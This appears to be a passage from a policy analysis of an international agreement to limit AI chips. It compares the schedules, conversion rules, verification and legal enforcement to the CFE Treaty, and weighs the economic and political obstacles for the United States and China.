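Monitoring could reveal how chips are used as well as how many there are. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to check that the owner had described it truthfully. This would require less trust than a lock that tries to recognise forbidden work, but inspectors would need continuing access.

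A government could end that access by expelling them. At the speed assumed earlier, a million H100s would need only about 17 minutes to reach 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 12 days, which would give other states some time to respond. Preparing the software and connecting the chips would add to these times.

The parties could slow a breakout by keeping the switches that connect the chips at another site, much as the Soviet Union promised to store tanks and artillery separately east of the Urals. Chips still in use would need at least some of their switches, so this measure suits idle chips best. The parties could also place the facility in a third country, although the owner might not trust that country to return the chips.

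### The case for conversion

A million H100s cost about $34 billion at their release price. Shredding them would destroy equipment that could still help doctors, scientists and businesses, and some of that work would pose little danger. An agreement that kept part of this capacity in use would do less harm to people who had done nothing wrong.

Allowing conversion might also make an agreement possible. The Soviet Union had the largest surplus and wanted the option to convert weapons, which the treaty included. There is no evidence that it would have refused to sign without that option, but the other parties gave up little by allowing it. Governments and companies with the most chips would probably ask for something similar.

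A strict rule could also lead owners to hide or export their chips. According to Wallner, the cost of destroying weapons encouraged CFE states to export them instead. An owner would lose far more income by destroying a chip than a state lost by cutting up an old tank, so the incentive to evade the rule could be stronger. Converting a chip and keeping it on the register is safer than losing track of an intact one.

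Reversible methods may also be easier for governments to accept. A government that refuses to destroy its chips because it fears a rival will cheat and leave it behind might agree to lock them or put them under supervision if it could recover them when the agreement failed. But being able to recover chips would also help a government that planned to break the agreement, so each party would have to decide whether that protection was worth making it more tempting for others to cheat.

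These are good reasons to allow some form of conversion, especially while nobody has tested an agreement in practice, but they do not justify giving full credit for every restriction. A converted chip keeps some of its value because it can still do useful AI work, which is also why it remains a risk.

### How much credit should a converted chip earn?

Copying the CFE quota would be a mistake. If an agreement allowed one million chips and let owners convert another 5.7% outside the limit, it would exempt 57,000 chips, more than 3,500 times the draft's 16-chip threshold. If those chips were H100s and their owner removed the restrictions, together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under five hours.

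The treaty's minimum of 150 items would also be too generous for chips. If every party were allowed 150 H100s outside the limit, one party's allowance could reach the same level in about 11 weeks. The Soviet Union could convert 749 tanks without creating a comparable danger, because it would have had to rebuild their guns and armour before using them in battle.

A better rule would give partial credit based on how much computing power a permanent change removed. An H100 slowed to the speed of an H20 would count as 0.15 of an H100 instead of zero. Locked, relocated or monitored chips would still count in full because their computing power would be unchanged.

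Suppose a company owned 200,000 H100s and were allowed to keep the equivalent of 100,000. It could destroy half of them, or it could slow about 118,000 to 15% of their original speed and leave the other 82,000 alone. The slowed chips would count as about 18,000 H100s, so the company would meet the limit without destroying any chips.

Slowing chips instead of destroying them would let a company keep all its memory and much of its ability to run models, while cutting its total arithmetic speed in half. This kind of conversion would not need a separate quota if the slowdown were truly permanent. If it could realistically be reversed, the parties could cap the number of slowed chips and require inspectors to test a random sample each year.

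Conversion depends on a method that manufacturers have not shown they can apply to chips already in service. They could build one into future chips, and the parties could approve it once independent engineers had tried and failed to defeat it. Until then, owners could keep surplus chips idle under seal for a limited time, but those chips should still count in full toward the treaty's limits. If no method were approved by the deadline, the owners should have to destroy them.

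## How long should a reduction period for AI chips be?

A 40-month reduction period like the CFE Treaty's would let owners of surplus AI chips keep most of their benefit, and new production could far exceed the reductions before the period ended.

### What an owner would keep

Suppose a chip owner met the treaty's minimums of 25%, 60% and 100%, but waited for each deadline before destroying anything. It would keep the following:

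| Months | Length | Surplus still working | Equivalent months of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 16 months | 100% | 16.0 |
| 17–28 | 12 months | 75% | 9.0 |
| 29–40 | 12 months | 40% | 4.8 |
| Total | 40 months | | 29.8 |

The owner would get 29.8 months of full use out of 40, or about three quarters. If it destroyed chips at an even pace within each phase, it would still get 23.3 months, or 58%.

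The delay mattered less for tanks than it would for AI chips, because a surplus tank in a depot produced nothing while it waited to be cut up and was dangerous only if an army used it. States had little to gain by keeping surplus tanks until the deadline, and most moved faster than the schedule required.

An AI chip can run every day until it is destroyed, and what it produces can outlast it. A company could finish training a model in month 15, shred the chips in month 16 and keep copies of the model. If the surplus were a million H100s, 29.8 months of use at the speed assumed earlier would provide about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, enough for nearly 80 training runs of 10²⁷ operations. Each run would be a thousand times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A verified ban on large training runs would prevent such training, but the chips could still do other sensitive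 work, such as AI research.

Owners would also profit from delaying destruction. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) estimates that an H100 rented out 70% of the time at $2.35 an hour earns about $12,000 a year after running costs. (GPUs are the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells.) At that rate, the CFE schedule would let an owner earn almost $30,000 from the average surplus H100 before destroying it, not far below the chip's release price of $34,000. Rents might rise further if an agreement made chips scarce.

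### The effect of new production

Factories can add AI chips much faster than armies added tanks. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If the total computing power ever produced grew at that rate, it would increase about 21-fold over a 40-month reduction period (2.5^3.33 ≈ 21). The chips that existed at the start would then make up about 4.7% of all the capacity produced by the end.

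The table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world total at the end of 2025.

| Month | Total produced, in H100-equivalents | Starting stock as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 100% |
| 16 | 68 million | 29% |
| 28 | 170 million | 12% |
| 40 | 424 million | 4.7% |

The calculation assumes that the starting stock built up at the same rate as later growth and that no chips are retired. Retirements would make the starting stock's share of working capacity even smaller, because the oldest chips would usually be retired first.

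The second assumption is roughly right. Steady growth of 2.5-fold a year implies that 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last year before the count. Epoch AI estimates that more than 10 million were sold in 2025. If sales were exactly 10 million, the starting stock's share at month 40 would be 5.6% instead of 4.7%.

Continued growth is the least certain assumption. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed once. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But even if sales stayed level from the first day, the starting stock would be only about a quarter of the capacity produced by month 40.

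Destroying existing chips would therefore achieve little without a limit on new ones. At the current growth rate, factories could replace half the starting stock in just over five months. A ceiling that covered new chips would still work in theory, but the surplus would keep growing. If the ceiling were half the starting stock, owners would have to destroy about 40 times as much computing power by month 40 as on the first day, so it would make more sense not to build those chips.

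The draft by Scher and colleagues allows its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to limit the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. But the annual limit is optional, and either country could block it because the council decides by consensus. An agreement to eliminate chips would need a production limit that applied automatically from the first day.

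The size of the limit would depend on how long chips last. Under a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents, owners would need about 2 million replacements a year if chips last five years, or 1.25 million if they last eight. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so manufacturers would have to cut output drastically.

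With an exchange rule, no one would need to predict how long chips will stay in service. A factory could release a new chip only after its buyer had destroyed at least as much computing power. Owners could still replace old chips with more efficient ones, much as Greece and Turkey modernised their tank forces under the CFE Treaty, but total computing power would not grow.

### Would old chips lose their value anyway?

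To avoid the work of destroying surplus chips, the parties to a chip agreement could wait for them to wear out or become obsolete, much as the CFE parties let some Russian tanks decay outdoors.

Chips wear out too slowly for a surplus to disappear through ordinary failures in 40 months. Zeoli cites records from Delta, an American research computer, whose operators replaced six of its 1,056 A100 and H100 chips. The records cover about two and a half years for the A100s and about five months for the H100s. The replacement rates were 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. At those rates, only 1% to 3% of a surplus would fail in 40 months. The H100 rate is based on two replacements, however, and failures could become more common as chips age.

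Even if 9% of chips failed permanently each year, almost three quarters would still work after 40 months. People often quote this much higher failure rate, which comes from a 54-day period in which Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs rather than permanent failures, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

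Cloud companies also keep old chips for a long time. Google's cloud service retired Nvidia's P100 nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, though both chips still worked. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020.

How quickly chips lose economic value is more controversial. Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over its expected useful life, so assuming a longer life raises their reported profits. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) puts it at one or two, because Nvidia now releases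 new chips every year.

Nvidia replies that its customers use periods of four to six years, based on how long they have used the chips. The owners disagree with each other. In 2025, Amazon lowered its estimate of how long some of its servers would last, while Meta raised its own estimate, the National Law Review reports.

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) explains why both sides have good evidence. A chip can work perfectly and still be economically obsolete if a newer one does the same work for much less. Rental prices show this loss of value, though the decline is not steady. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, according to Zeoli, and one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. By March 2026, they had risen to $2.35 as demand outgrew supply. Rents for the older A100 have fallen by about 18% a year since 2020, a rate that would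 halve a chip's rent in 40 months, but the A100 still earns roughly three times what it costs to run.

Chips also stay useful for the most demanding work longer than a short economic life would suggest. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. For five recent designs, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5 years. A chip released at the start of a 40-month reduction period could therefore still be training some of the world's largest models at the end of it.

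Waiting for surplus chips to wear out or become obsolete would be even less of a substitute for destroying them under an agreement that limited production. Old chips lose value mainly because better ones replace them, so a limit on new chips would help old ones keep their value. An H100 will also do as many operations per second in month 40 as it does today, and better training methods could let it produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

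### Ways to reduce use before destruction

An agreement could limit how much owners benefit from the delay without requiring them to destroy all their surplus chips at once. The table compares several options over 40 months, assuming that owners use those chips as much as the rules allow.

| Rule for the surplus | Equivalent months of full use | Share of 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| CFE minimums | 29.8 | 75% |
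| CFE phases in reverse: 40% gone by month 12, 75% by month 24, the rest by month 40 | 23.2 | 58% |
| CFE minimums, with the remaining chips held to half their normal work after month 4 | 16.9 | 42% |
| All surplus switched off and sealed by month 4 | 4.0 | 10% |

Sealing the surplus makes by far the largest difference. Inspectors could disconnect the racks, put numbered seals on them and watch them with cameras and power meters. If someone secretly restarted 10,000 H100s, the chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires owners to switch off hardware when inspectors cannot verify how they are using it. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for remote monitoring. The agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide.

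But a seal only reveals tampering. A government that expelled the inspectors could put its full surplus back to work, perhaps within days. Sealing therefore solves the problem of daily use but leaves the risk of a sudden breakout, which falls only as owners destroy chips.

Larger early quotas reduce both risks. Their disadvantage is that destroyed chips cannot be recovered if inspectors later find that the register was wrong or that a rival had hidden part of its stock.

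CFE states could scrap their oldest tanks first, and chip owners would want to do the same. If total computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old provide about 16% of it. If half the total is surplus, the first CFE quota, a quarter of the surplus, would be 12.5% of the total. Owners could meet that quota entirely with old chips, some of which they would soon have retired anyway.

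Destroying the newest chips first would remove those with the longest useful lives and give inspectors fewer chips to handle for the same amount of computing power. A million H100-equivalents is about 435,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips but more than 3 million A100s. Counting in H100-equivalents may also understate what new chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

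Owners would object strongly to losing their best hardware. The chips they kept would use more electricity for the same work, and some would lack the built-in keys that help inspectors identify them. A fairer rule would require each quota to include old and new chips in the same proportions as the owner's surplus.

Owners could also keep using some surplus chips under restrictions. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors limit a chip's speed, its memory bandwidth, its links to other chips or the precision of its calculations. This would help services that cannot stop immediately. But moving approved work onto surplus chips would free an owner's other chips for training, so restricted use should be allowed only briefly and only for essential services.

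### Reasons to allow more time

The work of destroying the chips is not a strong reason for a long reduction period. Scaling up the earlier estimates suggests that destroying 10 million chips in one year instead of 40 months would take about 1,300 workers and 25 teams of inspectors. Training that many inspectors might take some months, but not years.

Inspectors need time to check the register before destruction begins, because owners who shredded chips during the check could destroy evidence of false declarations. The CFE Treaty limited each state to two reduction sites in its first 120 days for a similar reason. Sealing can start during the check because sealed chips remain available for inspection.

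Customers would need time as well. A hospital or business using a surplus chip would have to move its work to one that the owner could keep. Software can often move between data centres over a network, though engineers might have to rewrite a program if the new chip comes from a different company. Some rental contracts also run for years. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed one to rent out A100s until 2029.

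Operators also need spare chips in case some fail during a job. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a study of the Delta computer, projects that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity for this. A company allowed 100,000 chips might therefore be able to promise customers only 83,000 to 95,000, and would need time to work out which services would fit.

The best argument for a long period is that it lets two rivals destroy chips in stages, so each can check that the other has met one deadline before giving up more of its own chips. Under the CFE schedule, a party that sees the other cheat at the first deadline still has three quarters of its surplus. A shorter period divided into several smaller steps would provide the same protection.

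This only works if both sides have something to give up, and in the earlier example of equal ceilings, China did not. The parties could tie each American step to a different kind of Chinese step, such as opening chip factories to inspectors.

### The timetable in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set a much faster pace for registering chips than the CFE Treaty set for destroying weapons. Each party has 120 days to find and declare clusters, and must then update its register at least every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips.

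Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged version, in which parties would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. This would match the order in which inspectors could find the sites, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could give states more opportunity to hide chips.

The draft has no schedule for reducing the total stock. Its only deadline for removing chips applies to a state that leaves the agreement. That state must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, either transfer its large clusters to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. For a country with millions of chips, this deadline would be far tighter than the CFE Treaty's 40 months. It would also be hard to enforce against a government that had already decided to leave.

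Appendix C of the draft describes how governments might reach such an agreement in six stages. Scher and colleagues call this sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information on data centres and announce large training runs in advance.
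3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the extra time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world puts those solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely.

Although none of the stages calls for destroying chips, their order would suit an elimination agreement because tracking and testing come before any binding limits. If governments had already done that work, inspectors could start sealing chips soon after the agreement took effect.

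### A two-year schedule

These considerations point to a period of about two years, with the surplus under seal for most of it. One possible schedule would be:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| First day | A production limit takes effect, and owners stop moving chips without approval |
| Month 4 | Owners have declared all their chips and sealed the surplus |
| Month 12 | Owners have destroyed 40% of the surplus |
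| Month 18 | Owners have destroyed 75% |
| Month 24 | Owners have destroyed the rest |

Essential services could keep some surplus chips running under restrictions until month 12. For a surplus of 10 million chips, owners would have to destroy an average of 500,000 a month after month 4, twice the rate in the earlier 40-month example.

Two years would also leave time to find out whether conversion can work. Scher and colleagues think engineers might be able to add secure controls to existing chips within one to two years, if governments were already tracking the chips. That estimate is optimistic, and the controls might not include a permanent way to slow a chip. If engineers had no approved conversion method by month 18, owners would still have six months to destroy the last quarter of the surplus.

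Some parties would probably miss a deadline, as six did under the CFE Treaty. A late party could still use its intact chips in a breakout, but it would earn nothing from the delay while the seals held.

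## Does the precedent hold for chips that are privately owned and in demand?

A schedule for destroying chips works only if governments can make the owners follow it. This was simple for the CFE governments because their own armed forces held most of the weapons. But companies hold most AI chips, earn money from them and can move them abroad. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, are also rivals.

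### Who would have to destroy the chips?

The CFE Treaty counted each weapon against the state whose forces held it, so an American tank in Germany counted against the American ceiling. Chips are harder to assign. According to Epoch AI, Google divides its chips among its AI researchers, its other products and outside customers. Meta rents chips from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft gets some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its customers.

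The owner and user of a chip can be in different countries, and the chip itself in a third. If an American company owns 50,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese company, each of the three governments could argue that another should order the chips' destruction.

Making the host country responsible is the most practical choice, because only its police can enter the building. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes this approach, making each party responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction. But an American company could then reduce the United States' liability by shipping chips to Malaysia. An agreement could close this gap by making the owner's home state responsible if the host failed to act. The home state could not send inspectors into a Malaysian building, but it could fine the parent company.

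Each government would also have to divide its liability among companies. In the earlier example of equal ceilings, the United States would have to give up nearly two thirds of its computing power. The simplest rule would make every owner destroy the same share, but it would treat a hospital's chips like those running a video generator. Alternatively, a company with more valuable work could pay another to destroy extra chips in its place.

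The United States has used a similar system for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to phase them out, it let companies trade production allowances, provided that each trade slightly reduced total output.

Concentrated ownership would help, because orders to the five largest owners would cover most chips. By Epoch AI's count, their share of the world's AI computing power grew by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. But these owners serve many customers. Epoch AI thinks the leading AI developers probably use less than half of all AI computing power, so a deep cut would also affect many businesses that have nothing to do with the most advanced models. Lenders could lose money too, since CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against its chips.

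### What legal power would a government need?

A treaty binds states, which then need domestic laws to bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest arms control precedent for this. It requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. Companies that handle certain chemicals above set amounts must declare them, and many must admit international inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that put these duties into effect. If an American plant owner refuses an inspection, the government can ask a court for a warrant.

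The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for inspecting private property than for destroying it. The chemical weapons it required states to destroy belonged to governments, while chemical companies could keep their plants and continue making ordinary products. A chip agreement that copied the convention's rule on conduct abroad would also leave a gap, because the convention requires states to apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad but not to their companies abroad.

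The ozone law supports a limit on making new chips more than an order to destroy existing ones. It ended production of the most harmful chemicals but let people keep the refrigerators that contained them.

American governments have occasionally ordered people to destroy their own property. In 1928, the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state order cedar trees cut down because they spread a disease to apple orchards. In 2018, the federal government told owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court overturned that rule in 2024 because the law the government relied on did not cover bump stocks. If the federal government wanted to eliminate chips, it should therefore get specific authority from Congress instead of relying on a broad reading of an old law.

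Scher and colleagues suggest another way to bring chips into monitored sites. Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government can take private property for public use if it compensates the owner. Even where the law did not require compensation, companies might make it a condition of their consent.

Passing the necessary laws could take longer than destroying the chips. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspectors did not visit American chemical companies until 2000. A similar delay would use up an entire two-year reduction period, so the parties should pass their laws before it starts.

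China's government could probably issue an order more quickly, because its courts rarely block it on security matters. But it would have trouble finding smuggled chips. A company that declared them would reveal its suppliers, and American prosecutors could use that information. The parties could promise not to prosecute anyone based on the register. This would reward some past smuggling, but without that promise many of these chips would probably stay hidden.

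### What are surplus chips worth?

Surplus tanks cost money to keep, whereas recent AI chips earn substantial rents. Published rental prices vary with the type of contract. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts for the H100 and reports that chips available without a contract were sold out from February to April 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the prices customers paid with those providers advertised. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices for 17 GPU models from 75 providers.

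| Chips | Date in 2026 | Rent per chip per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | April | $2.10–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, price paid | Mid-October | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| H100, advertised price | Mid-October | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
| Models from 2024 or later, advertised price | November | $5.45 | Sarı |
| Models from 2020 to 2023, advertised price | November | $1.60 | Sarı |
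| Oldest models, advertised price | November | $1.06 | Sarı |

The 2020–2023 group rents for less than an H100 because it includes cheaper models. Since October 2024, the newest group's advertised price has more than doubled and the oldest group's has fallen by 40%.

At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented 70% of the time would bring in about $16,800 a year. Zeoli's estimates imply running costs of about $2,400, which would leave $14,400. Belarus expected to pay about $8,800 to eliminate each surplus weapon, and an owner who eliminated an H100 would lose more than that in income within eight months. If each chip in a surplus of 10 million earned as much, eliminating them would deprive their owners of about $144 billion a year. BICC put the cost of the whole CFE disarmament process at no more than $1–2 billion.

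The $144 billion figure probably overstates what owners would lose, because destroying so many chips would raise rents for the rest. If every owner destroyed half its chips and hourly rents doubled, owners would earn about as much as before. Owners with no surplus to destroy would profit. Cloud companies might therefore accept equal percentage cuts more readily than that figure suggests, and their customers, who would pay the higher rents, might become the stronger opponents.

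Demand could also fall. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose during 2026 while the prices customers paid for AI output plunged. That reduces the margins of companies that rent chips to sell AI services. By late November, some rents were falling too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX had cut its rents and Anthropic had returned chips.

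Rents would have to fall much further before owners gave up their chips willingly. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip's value approaches zero once it costs more to run than it can earn. At the running costs above, an H100 would reach that point if its rent fell to about 40 cents an hour, 85% below the October price. Even chips from 2020 still have customers. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this to limited power supplies and to older data centres that suit older chips.

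If demand for chips slumped, owners would object less to destroying theirs, but they would also have more reason to sell to any country that would buy, much as Belarus preferred selling its tanks to destroying them.

### Could owners move the chips first?

The CFE Treaty's limits applied only west of the Urals, and the Soviet Union moved 57,300 weapons east of the Urals before it signed. A limit on chips in one region would achieve even less, because people can use chips remotely.

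Moving chips would also be faster than moving tanks. A packaged Nvidia DGX H100 server holds eight chips and weighs about 170 kilograms. A cargo plane carrying 100 tonnes of these servers could move about 4,700 chips, so 22 flights could move 100,000. Running them would be harder, because the chips alone would need about 70 megawatts at the new site. But an owner could store them in a warehouse until a data centre was ready.

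Owners could also reduce their apparent holdings without moving any chips, by selling them to an affiliate in another country. The result would depend on how the agreement counted chips. The table covers the case where the owner sells while talks continue and the other country stays outside the agreement.

| What the owner does | Counted by location | Counted by legal owner | Counted by parent company |
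|---|---|---|---|
| Ships chips to its own site abroad | Missed | Counted | Counted |
| Sells chips to a foreign affiliate but leaves them in place | Counted | Missed | Counted |
| Ships chips to a foreign affiliate and sells them to it | Missed | Missed | Counted |
| Sells and ships chips to an unrelated foreign buyer | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An agreement should count a chip if a party has authority over either the chip's location or its owner's parent company. This would cover every transfer except a sale to an unrelated buyer abroad. The parties could discourage such sales by basing reduction liabilities on holdings on the day talks began instead of the day they signed.

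Suppose a company has 100 chips when talks begin and will have a limit of 60. Before the signing, it sells 30 to a country outside the agreement. If the parties count chips at signature, the company has 70 and must destroy ten, which leaves 90 working chips in the world. If they use the number it had when talks began, it must destroy 40 of its remaining 70, which leaves 30 at home and 30 abroad, the total of 60 that the parties intended. A company that expected talks could still sell before they began, so the parties might choose a date several months earlier and use manufacturers' records to reconstruct who owned the chips then.

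A freeze on transfers during the talks would be simpler, but factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so a complete ban on cross-border shipments would cut off new supplies to both the United States and China. It would also preserve the American lead, and a government satisfied with the freeze could drag out the talks. A better version would allow deliveries to registered sites in participating countries, ban shipments anywhere else, and expire after six months unless the parties renewed it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such rule for the negotiating period, since its ban on scattering or hiding chips applies only once the agreement is in force.

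A worldwide agreement would remove the incentive to ship chips elsewhere, but it would bind only the states that joined. Under the draft, parties would deny non-parties access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. This could stop non-parties from buying more chips, but not from using those they already had.

Existing export controls show how hard it is to stop shipments. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case in which smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At the H100's release price, $160 million would buy about 4,700 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling into China through 2025.

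Location checks could help establish where a chip is. A trusted computer at a known place would run the same signature check that inspectors could use to identify the chip, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the computer. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network traffic can delay it.

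The method is too coarse for some borders. It could show that a chip was near Singapore, for example, but not whether it was in Singapore or across the strait in Malaysia. It also works only if the chip is switched on, is connected and has a secret key that nobody has copied. Inspectors would still need to visit chips in storage, and a chip that stopped replying could be broken, unplugged or in transit.

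Even a reliable location check does not identify who is using a chip. Parekh describes new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. Those chips may be where their owners say they are. An agreement that capped each country's chips would need rules on remote customers, or a country could destroy its own chips and rent replacements from abroad.

### Would rivals agree?

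The CFE Treaty came at an unusually favourable moment. The Cold War was ending, the Soviet Union was already withdrawing from Eastern Europe, and governments wanted to spend less on their armies. Today, the United States and China both want more computing power, and each regards the other's AI industry as a threat. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

Scher and colleagues reply that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give the two governments a shared motive. If nobody can control such a system, it would endanger the country that built it as much as its rivals, so each government would have a selfish reason to stop racing to build one.

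The argument depends on whether governments believe superintelligence can be controlled. A government that expects it to be powerful but controllable has a strong reason to build it first, and warnings about its power may only make that government hurry. Only a government that doubts anyone can control it has reason to give up its own chips if its rival does the same. Both governments would have to reach that view at about the same time, and each would have to believe the other had.

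There is some public support for restraint. Scher and colleagues note that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. Phillips writes that opposition to building AI facilities was an issue in the November 2026 US elections. This opposition could make limits on new data centres more popular, though many voters may care more about electricity bills and land than about superintelligence.

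The two governments have also agreed on a narrower AI risk. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a useful precedent for talks, but it didn't require either side to give up equipment or admit inspectors.

Their conduct in 2026 suggests that they do not consider chips a danger to everyone. In January, the US government began considering licences case by case for sales to China of the H200, an H100 with more memory. It would be unlikely to allow more sales to its rival if it saw chips as such a danger. By late November, Parekh was describing Chinese AI companies as shut out by curbs on smuggled chips, remote access and training on the output of American models. Both policies treat chips as a source of commercial or strategic advantage.

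Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development, and that the political will for their agreement does not exist. But political conditions can change quickly, as they did before the CFE Treaty, which followed 16 years of fruitless talks.

Even governments that share a fear might supervise chips rather than destroy them, because supervision would preserve most of the chips' economic value. Destruction becomes more attractive only if governments also fear a sudden breakout. In that case, they would have to trust each other enough to reach an agreement but too little to rely on monitoring. The CFE parties were in a similar position, but they were giving up weapons that many of them no longer wanted.

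The unequal cuts would be another obstacle. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their draft, even though the draft would let American companies keep their chips. Equal ceilings would also take away most of those chips. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut when its alliance was falling apart and its economy was in trouble. The United States is under no comparable pressure, so it would probably demand other concessions in return.

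Other countries would also need a reason to join. Belfield's proposal would reward them with chips. An agreement to eliminate chips would leave fewer to offer, though the parties could reserve part of the total for countries that joined. The parties could also put considerable pressure on countries that refused. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.
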